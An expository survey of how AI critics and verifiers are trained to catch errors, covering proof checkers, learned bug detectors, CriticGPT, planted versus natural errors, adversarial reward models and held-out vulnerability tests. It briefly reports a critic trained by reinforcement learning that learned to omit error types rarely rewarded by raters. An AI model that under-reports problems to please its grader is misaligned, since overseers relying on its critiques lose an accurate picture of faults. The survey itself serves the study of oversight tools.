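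With 2²⁰ candidates, a learner with 262,144 training solutions could have no information about three-quarters of the groups. If it accepts at least half of the correct solutions, it has at least a one-in-three chance of also accepting faulty ones. More data would solve the problem, but the researchers' upper bound on the amount needed is about 145 million training solutions for a verifier that accepts 90% of correct solutions on 95% of problems. When the learner had all the correct solutions to each problem, the bound was 370 problems.

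The secret group is an extreme case of a new kind of error, because the other groups give no hint of it. A single labelled example would reveal it. *Verify to Amplify* examines a similar set of candidates, but its learner judges solutions one at a time and finds out after each judgement whether the solution was correct. If the learner must never accept a faulty solution, it can end up rejecting |H| − 1 correct ones, which is more than a million with 2²⁰ candidates. If it may accept one faulty solution, it makes at most one mistake, because it can accept everything until a faulty solution gets through and then reject that kind.

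Many real tasks have more structure. The sample need not grow with |H| if the set of candidates is closed under intersection, meaning that for any two candidates, some candidate accepts exactly the solutions they both accept. Balcan and colleagues give an example with n possible axioms, of which only some are legitimate. Each candidate allows a different selection of axioms, so there are 2ⁿ candidates, but the sample only has to grow in proportion to n. When a correct solution uses an axiom, the learner can accept that axiom in every later solution.

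A river-crossing puzzle works in the same way. A farmer has to ferry a fox, a chicken and some corn across a river without leaving the fox alone with the chicken or the chicken alone with the corn. A learner could collect the moves that appear in correct solutions and reject all others. It would reject a move that leaves the fox alone with the chicken, even if it had never seen that mistake and knew nothing about foxes. It would also reject any valid move it hadn't seen. Anomaly detection relies on a similar principle.

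So a critic that learns from correct work can find new kinds of error when correct solutions are made of recurring parts. Algebra and programming have such parts, but a program made only of familiar operations can still do the wrong thing.

### Proof checkers and the wrong theorem

A formal proof checker is an extreme case of checking because it uses no examples of faults. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean, the system most popular with mathematicians, does this with a small program called the kernel. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that every proof has to pass the kernel before users consider it valid.

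A proof assistant's kernel checks whether each step of a proof obeys the rules, so it rejects an invalid step whether the cause is a forgotten minus sign or a misunderstanding that nobody has had before. This disproves the general claim that finding a new kind of error requires examples of it. The guarantee holds only if the writer expresses everything in a language with complete and explicit rules.

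The guarantee also depends on the kernel applying its rules correctly. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Lean's kernel accepted a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known claim about sequences of whole numbers, because the kernel omitted one check. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Lean now includes a kernel with a machine-checked proof of consistency, which rules out this sort of programming mistake in that kernel but not bugs in the compiler that builds it.

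A more lasting limitation is that a proof checker can't detect when someone has stated a different theorem from the one they meant to prove. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, uses Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. The theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. The Lean version in the post applies to all natural numbers, which in Lean include zero. This version is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but Lean accepts it as a properly formed statement.

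Lean would at least reject any proof of this version. A statement that is true but not what the writer intended is more dangerous. If the writer accidentally required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no number would qualify, so the theorem would be trivially true and Lean would accept a proof of it.

Papers and their formal versions differ often enough to matter. Xena reports that for about 38 of 290 OpenAI mathematics papers that came with Lean code, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that the code passed could easily have assumed so. Checking a statement can also be a lot of work. In a recent formal proof, the statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate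 of them.

The written argument can also differ from the formal one. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, doesn't correspond to the proof in its paper. The Lean proof can be valid and still provide no evidence that the written one is. An AI translator that has to produce code Lean accepts may repair a faulty step or change its meaning.

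In all these cases, the formal text differs from what someone intended or wrote elsewhere. The kernel checks only the formal text, so improving its rules would not help it detect the difference. A language model is far less reliable at checking individual steps, but it can compare the paper with the code and notice that they differ.

### What only experiments can settle

The theory doesn't determine how a pretrained critic will behave. In the formulas, all candidate verifiers start out equally plausible, whereas a pretrained model already has strong tendencies from training on correct work and discussions of mistakes. Fine-tuning on labelled faults might strengthen its tendency to check work. It might also teach the model shortcuts, like comparing the two numbers in Jane's problem, that fit the labels just as well as checking would.

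If researchers remove one kind of error from the fine-tuning data, a critic that only matches should flag those errors about as often as it flags sound work, while a critic that checks should catch many of them. The checking critic should do best on problems that it can solve or whose answers it can test. A critic could also catch the errors by rejecting everything unfamiliar, as the learner in the river-crossing puzzle does, so the test also needs sound work that is as unusual as the faulty work, such as a correct proof by a rare method.

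## From planted errors to the errors that models make

To train a critic, developers need a lot of faulty work and a record of what is wrong with it. They can get both by planting errors. A program can put the wrong variable into 150,000 correct functions, or a person can edit working code and write down the change. Either way, each faulty version has a correct version to compare it with, so the location of the error is known.

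Natural errors are much harder to work with than planted ones. McAleese and colleagues, who trained CriticGPT at OpenAI, point out that many of ChatGPT's answers contain no severe problem, so critiques of them are less useful for training. Their contractors also often disagreed about which of two critiques was better. They agreed more when the code contained a planted bug with a description, because they could check whether each critique mentioned that bug.

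A critic trained on planted errors may learn the habits of whoever planted them. Someone asked to spoil a working program will usually change something already there, for example `<` to `<=`. A programmer who misunderstood the task may write code in which every line does what they intended, and a programmer in a hurry may leave out a check, so there is no wrong line to find. A critic could become excellent at spotting small alterations in otherwise careful work and still miss mistakes like these.

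### Bug detectors on real code

Researchers ran into this problem before they used large language models as critics. *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev, 2022) studied small neural networks that each looked for one kind of bug in Python code. The bugs were variable misuse (such as calculating a rectangle's area as `width * width` instead of `width * height`), wrong operators and swapped arguments. Earlier detectors had scored above 90% on tests full of planted bugs, but on real software repositories fewer than 10% of their warnings were correct.

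He and colleagues reproduced the failure in steps. They trained a detector on equal numbers of correct functions and functions with a planted variable misuse, and it was nearly perfect on a test set with the same mix. When they replaced the planted bugs in the test set with real ones from GitHub, precision fell by 7% and recall fell by 56%. After they added a large amount of correct code to the test set, as in a real repository, precision dropped to 3%.

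Precision collapsed mostly because sound functions far outnumber faulty ones in the researchers' final test for variable misuse, 61,539 to 336. A detector trained only on planted bugs caught 119 of the faulty functions and wrongly flagged more than 3,300 of the sound ones, or about 5%. With equal numbers of each, its precision would have been about 87%. The loss of recall is better evidence that the detector had learned patterns specific to how the bugs were planted. The training and test bugs were all variable misuses, so this loss also occurred within a single kind of error.

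To address this, the researchers trained the detector in two phases. The first used about 147,000 functions with planted bugs and an equal number without bugs. The second used 626 real bugs, taken from the history of public repositories, among almost 119,000 functions without bugs. The table compares this with other ways of training, using counts calculated from the published percentages.

| Training for variable misuse | Functions flagged | Real bugs among them (of 336) | Precision |
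|---|---|---|---|
| Planted bugs only | about 3,470 | 119 | 3% |
| Real bugs only | 0 | 0 | – |
| Planted and real bugs mixed together | about 1,430 | 81 | 6% |
| Planted bugs, then planted bugs among mostly sound code | 59 | 21 | 36% |
| Planted bugs, then real bugs among mostly sound code | 71 | 46 | 65% |

A second training phase on mostly correct code made the detector far less likely to report a bug, whether the bugs in that phase were planted or real. Using real bugs instead of planted ones in that phase more than doubled the number it found, from 21 to 46. For wrong operators, the number rose from 29 to 216, out of 491. The detectors learned something from a few hundred real bugs that they had not learned from roughly 150,000 planted ones, although for variable misuse the real bugs were useless unless the detector had trained on planted ones first.

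Training on real bugs can also teach a detector to flag code that isn't buggy. He and colleagues ran their finished detectors on current repositories and inspected 100 warnings of each kind. Of the warnings about operators, only six were bugs and 80 were code-quality issues, mostly lines such as `x == None` where Python convention prefers `x is None`. The detector had learned to flag them because programmers had "fixed" such lines in its training data. Of the warnings about swapped arguments, 80 were false alarms, mostly on functions that were specific to one repository and absent from the training data. A critic can therefore flag unfamiliar correct code as easily as an unfamiliar error.

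### CriticGPT

By 2024 researchers were building critics from large language models. McAleese and colleagues still relied mainly on planted bugs for CriticGPT, but they had people plant them. A contractor took code written by ChatGPT, edited in a subtle bug, and described it as if they had just found it in a code review. To make the task adversarial, the contractor was also supposed to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three runs. The researchers didn't enforce this rule strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find. They replaced the contractors' critic twice during the project, which meant that many of the bugs were ones an early version of CriticGPT sometimes missed.

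The researchers trained classifiers to tell edited code from sound code, to check that the edits left no obvious traces. Small classifiers struggled, which rules out an obvious trace. Larger ones did better, but the scores don't show whether they recognised the bugs or the contractors' style.

The researchers tested CriticGPT on planted bugs that they had kept out of training, and on natural bugs that an earlier contractor had noticed in ChatGPT's code. The human competition came from contractors with a median of five years' experience of Python, who took about 50 minutes over each critique. On the planted bugs, raters preferred the model's critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time. On the natural bugs they did so in 63% of cases. (OpenAI's announcement also gives 63%, but for a comparison with critiques by ChatGPT, which came out almost the same.)

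The natural bugs were easier for people to spot, which made the human reviewers harder to beat, so the smaller advantage there doesn't necessarily mean that the training transferred badly. Training on planted bugs also seems to have helped with natural ones. When the researchers trained critics only on unedited code, without planted bugs, the critics did much worse on both planted and natural bugs, at least according to an automated evaluation. The researchers suspect that the ratings became noisier without a known bug to look for. If so, planting bugs helped by making good critiques easier to recognise, and the particular bugs may have mattered less.

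However, a person had already caught every one of the natural bugs, so the test can't show whether CriticGPT finds the kinds of error that people overlook.

A further experiment comes closer to that. The researchers had CriticGPT criticise many ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of them unrelated to code. When it reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer using the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. A second contractor who rated "flawless" answers without a critique gave a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time.

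This is evidence that training on planted bugs in code can produce a critic that works on other subjects. The comparison between 24% and 6% overstates the critic's performance, though, because the 24% comes from answers the critic selected for review, while the 6% applies to "flawless" answers in general. The critique may also have influenced the reviewer, and OpenAI acknowledges that people sometimes make labelling mistakes after reading about a problem that the model invented. Even on these figures, about three-quarters of the critic's reports did not lead to a substantially lower rating.

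No one sorted the errors by kind, either. Fine-tuning data about Python wouldn't include a wrong date in a history answer, but the critic's pretraining text surely included many corrected dates. The experiment shows transfer to new subject matter, and perhaps to kinds of error absent from the fine-tuning data, but it can't separate the two.

According to an appendix to the same paper, however, the version of CriticGPT trained by reinforcement learning alone, which also reviewed the "flawless" answers, learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. Its performance relative to ChatGPT was better on planted bugs than on natural ones. It could also be less thorough than ChatGPT on natural bugs, partly because it had become more cautious about what it reported and partly because ChatGPT had trained with more computing power. Compared with a version of ChatGPT that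 had a more similar amount of training, it had higher precision and recall on natural bugs.

The rating method probably explains the omissions. Raters knew which bug a contractor had planted, so they had a clear reason to give a high score to a critique that mentioned it. A comment on some other problem was harder to verify and could count as a nitpick. Critiques would therefore seldom have earned a reward for mentioning a type of error that contractors almost never planted, even when the comment was right.

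Fine-tuning can therefore make a critic worse at catching errors it could already find. The critic may still be able to find them but be less likely to report them. CriticGPT's search procedure offers some support for this reading. In each of four rounds, the procedure makes the model quote and comment on another passage from the answer, samples four continuations and keeps the best two. It then picks one of 28 critiques, using the reward model's score plus a bonus for each passage quoted. With this search, CriticGPT was more thorough on both planted and natural bugs, although longer critiques also tend to contain more invented problems. The paper doesn't report whether the additional bugs it found included the omitted types.

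The researchers also tried a harder test, using problems from programming competitions. ChatGPT seldom solved these, so they sampled many solutions and paired one that passed all the tests with one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide which was which without running the code, and critiques from an early version of the critic gave them no significant help. The researchers suspect this was because finding a correct solution had taken many attempts, while the critic had only one attempt at each critique. The result also fits the idea that a critic must know what is correct to notice an error. Today's models solve far harder problems, so this result applies to the critics of 2024, but critics should still have the same difficulty when they review work near the limit of their own ability.

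### Familiar mistakes that models fail to recognise

If critics trained on planted errors miss natural ones, the obvious explanation is that the planted errors were the wrong ones. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, tested this by planting almost exactly the same mistakes that their models made.

The researchers wanted models to notice and fix errors in their own working, and used two simple tasks, multiplying four-digit numbers and solving 4×4 Sudoku puzzles. Multiplying 1234 by 5678 step by step, for example, involves adding 9872 and 86380 to get 96252. A planted error might be an extra carry, giving 106252. The training text then continued with "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. The models learned to produce the admission and the correction, but the researchers excluded the wrong step from the loss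 so that the models would not learn to make it. A fifth of the training solutions contained one to four planted errors at random places.

The researchers designed the planter by studying the mistakes that models made in multiplication, including wrong carries and single wrong digits. To test how well it imitated them, they collected 100 solutions with a natural error from each of three models and had the planter produce 10,000 wrong versions of each step where an error occurred. The model's error, identical to the last digit, appeared among these versions in 95.3% of cases for Qwen2.5, 96.0% for Llama-3.2 and 99.0% for gemma-3.

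The main test gave a trained model an unfinished solution that ended in a wrong step and checked whether the next line it wrote acknowledged a mistake. The natural errors came from a counterpart of each model trained only on correct solutions, so they are very close to the tested model's own (on-policy) errors.

| Model and task | Planted errors recognised | Natural errors recognised |
|---|---|---|
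| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| gemma-3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

Recognising an error didn't guarantee fixing it. Qwen2.5 corrected 99% of the planted multiplication errors but only 40% of the natural ones, and in a quarter of its failures it repeated the wrong step.

The gemma-3 result in multiplication is less dramatic than the Sudoku result but more informative. Wu and colleagues measured how well the planter matched natural errors only for multiplication, so in Sudoku the models may have been making mistakes that the planter rarely produced. In multiplication, the planter could reproduce 99% of gemma-3's errors exactly, yet gemma-3 still failed to recognise four out of five of them. Training on a kind of error therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will recognise it.

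A plausible reason is where the errors occur. Planted errors were placed at random, often where the model would have calculated the right number itself, so the wrong one stood out. A natural error occurs where the model's own calculation goes wrong. If the model repeats the calculation as a check, it may well get the same wrong number and miss the error. Critics share the writer's mistake most often when a model judges its own work. Wu and colleagues similarly blame errors that depend on context, though they leave the exact mechanism open.

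The difference between planted errors and the natural errors that models make complicates any test of new kinds of error. A critic might catch 90% of planted errors of a kind absent from its training, yet catch very few natural errors of that kind. And if a critic misses natural errors of a new kind, it might have missed them even if the kind had been familiar. To separate the two effects, researchers need to compare new and familiar kinds within planted errors, and again within natural ones.

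The models in this experiment were very small, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and learned only by imitation. Llama-3.2 got only 2% of the multiplications right even after training on correct solutions. The size of the drop doesn't indicate how a much larger critic would perform. It varied a great deal even within this experiment, and Qwen2.5 recognised most of its natural errors in multiplication, its best task.

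Wu and colleagues also asked language models to plant more realistic errors. The models often wrote that they were making a mistake, or made one that nobody would make.

### A shortcut in the repairs

Newer models are better at planting errors. In *RXSynth*, Eslamloo and Roy (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to write pairs of Java methods, each with a faulty version that can crash while running and a repaired version. Claude worked from one or two real bugs at a time, and 4,275 of its pairs passed the researchers' checks. The test set was 170 real pairs from public bug collections.

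They fine-tuned two small models, CodeBERT and CodeT5, on the artificial pairs. Given both versions of a real method in random order, CodeBERT picked the faulty one 70.4% of the time and CodeT5 74.8%, where guessing would give 50%. Neither model had trained on any of the real pairs, or on artificial pairs derived from the bug being tested, so what they learned from planted errors seems to have transferred to natural ones.

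A rule that ignores what the code does was better than both. It calls the shorter method faulty and guesses when the lengths are equal, which gives an accuracy of 84.7%. The rule works because repairing this sort of bug usually means adding code, such as a check for a missing value. The repaired method was longer in 78.8% of the real pairs and the same length in another 11.8%.

Eslamloo and Roy then looked at the 36 pairs in which the repair didn't make the method longer. On these, CodeBERT scored 54.2% and CodeT5 50.0%, about the same as guessing. Most of the two models' apparent knowledge of bugs was probably knowledge of what repairs look like. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had no training on the artificial pairs, picked the faulty method in 94.4% and 97.2% of the same 36 cases, so the large models were evidently using something other than length.

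It is less clear that the models could have found the bugs unaided, because a repair shown next to the fault practically reveals it. When Eslamloo and Roy showed the models one method at a time and named the type of crash to look for, both had an accuracy of about 69%. They flagged nearly all the faulty methods, but also 58.8% of the repaired ones. Some of those false alarms may result from the test's design, since a repaired method can still crash for another reason, and a missing check may be harmless if the rest of the program never passes in a bad value. But a programmer searching for unknown bugs would also have no repair for comparison. The bugs are also public, so the large models may have seen some of them and their repairs during pretraining.

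Another experiment shows how easily planted errors can contaminate a test. Eslamloo and Roy trained a simple statistical classifier on the artificial methods and measured how often it ranked a random faulty method above a random repaired one. It did so 57% of the time when they removed artificial pairs derived from the bugs in the test, and 83% when they left them in. None of the artificial methods was a copy, and even the closest had less than half in common with the method it was derived from, by one measure of shared code sequences. A critic can therefore seem to generalise when it was trained on examples derived from the test cases.

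### A planter that adapts to the critic

Planted errors don't have to come from a fixed list. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, set up a contest between two models, both based on Llama-3.1-8B. The generator takes a correct step from a mathematical solution and rewrites it to make it wrong. The process reward model then judges whether the step is correct. Its reward is +1 for a right judgement and −1 for a wrong one. The generator gets

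- +1 if its step is wrong and the reward model accepts it,
- 0 if its step is wrong and the reward model rejects it,
- −1 if its step is still correct.

An automatic checker tests whether the step is really wrong by comparing it with the original, for example by simplifying both formulas or evaluating them with numbers. The two models are trained in alternation. As the reward model gets better at detecting one kind of error, the generator receives less reward for producing it and has an incentive to produce another. Half of the reward model's examples are correct steps. The rest are wrong steps from both the current generator and earlier versions, so that the reward model can still detect older errors.

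One of the paper's examples shows the errors becoming subtler. A die has the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8. If the first roll is odd, all the odd numbers double, and if it is even, all the even numbers halve. The task is to find the probability of rolling a 2 next. Early in training, the generator miscounted the odd numbers. Later it misread the rule and doubled every number. Later still, it correctly found that the chance of a 2 is 2/6 after an odd roll and 1/6 after an even one, but then took the plain average, 1/4. An even first roll is twice as likely as an odd one, so the correct answer is 2/9.

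The researchers tested the reward model by using it to help other models, called solvers, work through problems. The solver proposed up to five versions of each step, and the reward model's scores guided the choice. The main comparison was with ReST-MCTS, a reward model whose training examples come from automated searches for solutions. The paper reports that adversarial training raised solver accuracy by an average of 3.4 percentage points, and by 5.3 points on JEEBench, a set of problems from an Indian entrance exam. But several of its printed averages don't match the scores they summarise. The individual scores give an average gain of about 2.3 points over four solvers and five benchmarks, and about 3.1 points on JEEBench.

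On MATH500, which has the same sort of problems as the training data, the adversarial model did slightly worse than ReST-MCTS on average. Its largest gain, about 5.2 points, was on olympiad problems. So adversarial training seems to help most when the problems are unfamiliar.

But solver accuracy on new problems doesn't measure how well a critic detects new kinds of error. A solver can improve because the reward model is better at rejecting ordinary algebra mistakes in unfamiliar problems. Juneja and colleagues also tested the reward model directly on steps that people had labelled, and it had higher precision and recall than the alternatives, but they didn't separate the errors by kind or remove any kind from training. To test for new kinds of error, they could have the automatic checker discard all unit errors from the training data, for example, and then count how many unit errors the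 reward model catches.

The reward model's failures suggest that it is limited by the kinds of error the generator can produce. It repeatedly accepted solutions that used a theorem without checking its conditions. In one example, GPT-OSS-120B had to decide whether the sum of (−1)^⌊√n⌋/√n converges, where ⌊√n⌋ is the square root of n rounded down. It applied a test for series whose signs alternate with every term, but the signs in this series come in runs of three minuses, then five pluses, then seven minuses, and so on. Juneja and colleagues think the generator has trouble producing errors of this kind, perhaps because it is too small, so the reward model gets little practice at catching them.

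People who label errors also miss some, and the researchers appear to have missed a second mistake in this example. They wrote that the series converges conditionally, but it diverges. Each run of terms with the same sign adds up to roughly 2, so the running total keeps rising and falling by about that amount.

Juneja and colleagues prove that the contest has an equilibrium, a point at which neither model can do better by changing its strategy alone, but they don't claim that training reaches it. Even at an equilibrium, the reward model has adapted only to the errors that this generator makes. The generator starts from a correct solution and puts an error in one step, so it rarely makes errors such as choosing a hopeless approach or leaving out a case.

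### Learning from a model's own faulty code

The alternative to planting errors more skillfully is to use natural errors and score the critiques another way. Xie and colleagues did this by rewarding a critique when it led to a program that passed its tests. Their critic and the model that wrote the programs both started as the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder. The faulty programs therefore contained natural errors of the critic's own parent model, the kind that Wu and colleagues' small models had so much trouble with.

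On a set of difficult competition problems, 7.88% of the original programs were correct. One round of critique and revision raised the share to 8.36%, both with the untrained critic and with a critic trained only by imitation. A critic trained with reinforcement learning raised it to 11.76%, and repeating the process five times raised it to 16.24%.

Most of that improvement came from breaking fewer correct programs. With the imitation-trained critic's advice, 3.52% of all programs went from wrong to correct, but 3.03% went from correct to wrong. After reinforcement learning, the figures were 4.73% and 0.85%. A single round of advice still fixed only about one wrong program in twenty. The critic's ability to judge whether a program was correct hardly changed, with an average F1 of 68.6% before reinforcement learning and 69.1% after it.

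A successful revision doesn't prove that the critic found the fault. Xie and colleagues report that revisions changed the code more when they followed the trained critic's advice than when they followed the untrained model's. Some of the trained critic's successes may therefore have come from recommending a different algorithm, without identifying what was wrong with the first one.

The critic did transfer beyond the model it trained with. On the same competition problems, it raised the share of GPT-4o's programs that were correct from 20.61% to 23.03% in one round and to 25.45% in five, though GPT-4o is a stronger model. On a second set of programming problems, GPT-4o gained more from its own critiques than from the trained critic's, and even more from those of the untrained Qwen model. On JudgeBench, a critic has to pick the better of two GPT-4o answers on subjects including general knowledge,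 reasoning and mathematics. The trained critic scored 64.3%, comparable to some stronger models, although its critique training used only code.

As with CriticGPT, these results test the critic on new writers and new subjects, but not necessarily on new kinds of error. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder probably make many of the same mistakes in competition problems, such as overlooking an empty list or choosing an algorithm that is too slow. Xie and colleagues did not check which of GPT-4o's mistakes were absent from the critic's training. That would be hard to establish afterwards, because the training set has more than 18,000 problems and no labels for the faults. Choosing a kind of error to leave out before training starts is much easier.

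## Tests that hold a whole kind of error out of training

To test whether a critic can find kinds of error missing from its fine-tuning data, researchers can sort their labelled errors into kinds, remove every example of some kinds, and fine-tune the critic on the rest. They then test it on new examples of both the kinds they kept and the kinds they removed, called held-out kinds. Finally, they give the same test to the base model, meaning the critic before fine-tuning.

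The last step is easy to skip because a good score on a held-out kind of error looks like success by itself. Suppose the held-out kind is integer overflow, where a calculation gives a number too large for the computer to store, and the test produces these results.

| Critic | Recall on the other kinds | Recall on integer overflow | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30% | 30% | 10% |
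| Fine-tuned without integer overflow | 60% | 45% | 10% |
| Fine-tuned on every kind | 60% | 60% | 10% |

The base model caught 30% of the errors of the held-out kind. Fine-tuning on the other kinds raised this to 45%, as the middle row shows, and fine-tuning on every kind raised it to 60%. About half of the benefit of fine-tuning therefore carried over to a kind of error absent from the fine-tuning data. If the base model had already caught 45%, the same middle row would have been evidence of no transfer.

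The bottom row is useful because some kinds of error are easier to find than others. Without it, nobody could tell whether 45% was low because overflows were held out of training or because they are hard to spot. The recalls can be compared fairly only if the false alarm rates match.

Even a perfect test of this sort covers only one of the meanings of "new" discussed earlier, in which the kind of error is absent from the fine-tuning data but probably present in the pretraining data.

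### An early test that held out tasks

*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) reports an early version of this test that held out tasks instead of kinds of error. The team collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 Unicorn had written for five simple tasks: sorting words alphabetically, tracking objects as people swap them, working out an order from clues, arithmetic, and closing nested brackets. People marked the first mistake in each solution for four of the tasks, and a program did so for the brackets. To score a point, a model had to name the step with the first mistake, or correctly answer that there was none.

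The researchers fine-tuned a much smaller model, PaLM 2 Otter, on four tasks and tested it on the fifth, holding out each task in turn. They compared it with Unicorn, which was not fine-tuned for these tasks but had three worked examples in its prompt. The last column of the table is calculated from the dataset's published counts.

| Held-out task | Small trained model | Larger prompted model | Always answering "no mistake" |
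|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 22.33% | 11.67% | 11.33% |
| Tracking objects | 37.67% | 18.00% | 13.33% |
| Logical deduction | 6.00% | 6.67% | 2.00% |
| Arithmetic | 26.00% | 22.00% | 20.67% |
| Brackets | 33.57% | 10.98% | 7.94% or 34.08% |

The small model did better than the larger one on four of the five tasks, but the larger model was very weak. In word sorting, it did barely better than a program that always answers "no mistake". The researchers' simulations suggested that, on most of the tasks, a classifier must be about 60 to 70% accurate for acting on its reports to fix more answers than it spoils. The small model's accuracy was far below that.

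The largest gain, on brackets, may not be real, because the two models were probably tested on different sets. The dataset has 986 bracket solutions, and the researchers used a selection of 592 for some of their tests. The larger model's 10.98% is 65 out of 592. The small model's 33.57% matches 331 out of 986, but no whole number out of 592 gives that percentage. In the full set, 336 solutions contain no mistake, so always answering "no mistake" would have scored higher than the small model.

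That leaves word sorting and object tracking as the convincing cases, and the object tracking result depends on the prompt. When the larger model wrote out its reasoning about each step, it scored 55.67% on object tracking, and GPT-4 scored 90.67% when it did the same. Tyen and colleagues didn't test the small model before fine-tuning it, so we can't tell how much of its performance came from training on the other four tasks.

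Holding out a task doesn't necessarily hold out a kind of mistake either. In the paper's word-sorting example, one step leaves the word "hypochlorite" out of the list. A solution to the swapping puzzle can lose an object in the same way. So the small model could have trained on the same kind of mistake it later found, but in a different task.

### VulnLLM-R and its held-out weaknesses

*VulnLLM-R*, published in December 2025, held out classes of error from the CWE catalogue. Its 7-billion-parameter model started as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and learned from the written analyses of two larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. The researchers had each teacher model analyse every training example eight times, and kept the shortest analysis that reached the right answer. Where every attempt failed, they added written advice about that class of weakness, such as checking that a divisor can't be zero,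 and tried again. This produced about 30% more training data. They removed the advice from the prompts before training because the model would not have it in use.

The small model first learned to reproduce the full analyses, then shorter summaries of them. Its training data covered 18 classes of weakness in Python functions and 31 in C and C++ functions. The test set covered those classes plus six more in Python and 14 more in C and C++.

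The researchers also trained two simpler versions for comparison. One learned from the teachers' raw analyses, including those that reached wrong answers, and the other learned to give the answer without reasoning. The table shows their F1 scores.

| Version | Python, all classes | Python, held-out classes | C, all classes | C, held-out classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.723 | 0.719 | 0.737 | 0.776 |
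| Raw analyses | 0.675 | 0.580 | 0.570 | 0.359 |
| Answers only | 0.797 | 0.497 | 0.784 | 0.683 |

The version trained on answers alone scored highest across all classes, but its score dropped on the held-out classes by 37.6% in Python and 12.9% in C. The full method lost almost nothing in Python and did better on the held-out classes in C. This roughly fits the distinction between matching and checking, if training on bare answers encourages a model to match and training on written analyses encourages it to check.

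Reasoning was not enough by itself, however. The version trained on raw analyses also wrote out its reasoning, and it had the worst score in the table on the held-out C classes. The full method also filtered out wrong analyses, added the advice and trained on summaries. Those steps must account for the difference, but this comparison doesn't separate their effects on held-out classes.

The model also had an F1 of 0.870 on Java, a language absent from its fine-tuning data. This shows good transfer between languages, but it doesn't test whether the model can find new kinds of error, because a weakness can have the same cause in Java as in C.

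### How new were the held-out classes?

The paper doesn't name the held-out classes or give the number of test examples they contain, which makes the result much harder to interpret. The Python test set has 71 vulnerable functions in 24 classes, so the six held-out classes contain about 18 if they are typical. A model that caught 13 of the 18 would have a recall of 72%, but with so few examples its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 88%. Although F1 was 0.719 on held-out classes and 0.723 overall, true performance on the held-out classes could therefore be much worse or much better than overall performance. The C figures are firmer because that test set has 507 vulnerable functions in 45 classes, so the 14 held-out classes would contain about 158 if they are typical.

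Leaving a class out of training shouldn't make it easier to find, so the higher score on held-out C classes is probably due to chance or to those classes being easier to begin with. Some of the C test programs come from Juliet, a collection of artificial programs written to test bug-finding tools, and others from real software. If Juliet supplied more of the held-out examples, that could explain the score. Testing a model trained on all 45 classes would have shown how easy the held-out ones were.

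Some of the held-out classes may also have had close relatives in training. The written advice covered 19 trained classes, including out-of-bounds reads, out-of-bounds writes, stack buffer overflows, and use of memory after its release. Heap overflows, or releasing the same memory twice, would therefore have been much like mistakes covered in training, despite their new catalogue numbers. In a later experiment on whole software projects, the researchers merged releasing memory twice with using released memory because the two labels can be interchanged.

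The test was fair in that the prompt gave the model no list of classes to look for. The model had to output whether the function was vulnerable and, if so, the most probable CWE number. The only class the prompt mentioned was CWE-79, cross-site scripting, as an example of the answer format. In an optional two-round version, the model first analysed the code four times to propose a few candidate classes itself, which then went into a second prompt.

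But the researchers describe their F1 score as a measure of identifying the correct CWE, so the model had to give a catalogue number. A model might work out from the code alone that a loop can never end, but it can't work out that the number for this weakness is 835. If the fine-tuning data contained no example of the class, the number must have come from pretraining or from a passing mention in a teacher's analysis. So the model had already met, somewhere in training, every held-out weakness that it labelled correctly.

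The researchers argue that the model's ability to generalise came from their training and not from existing knowledge, because the base model performed poorly. But their results for held-out classes don't include the base model, so they don't show how much fine-tuning helped on those classes. The row named "VulnLLM-R-base" in their table is the version trained on raw analyses, not the base model.

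A poor score from the base Qwen model could mean that it lacked the knowledge, or that it had the knowledge but failed to use it because it answered too quickly or checked too little. The second explanation seems more likely for most classes, because public descriptions of common weaknesses are so plentiful. In that case, fine-tuning would have taught the model to examine code carefully for weaknesses it had already learned about in pretraining. That would still be valuable to a programmer, but it would be little evidence that the model can find a weakness nobody has described.

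### Rare kinds and unfamiliar datasets

Two similar kinds of test measure something else. One compares common errors with rare ones. The other gives a model rules drawn from past errors instead of fine-tuning it. Before the model in *VulInstruct* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines a function, the system searches a collection of past vulnerabilities and supplies rules drawn from them. In one case, a messaging library had failed to check that a server's security certificate matched the server's name. The system used the repair to derive a rule that programs must verify the name, and this rule helped it find the same omission in a web filter.

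The researchers ranked 62 classes of weakness by how often they occurred in their test set and split the list in half. A model had to detect a weakness and correctly identify its cause. Their system did so for 38.4% of vulnerable functions in the 31 most common classes and 28.8% in the 31 least common. They compared it with GPTLens, which doesn't look up past cases. In GPTLens, one model proposes vulnerabilities and another criticises the proposals. It scored 25.8% on the common classes and 24.9% on the rare ones.

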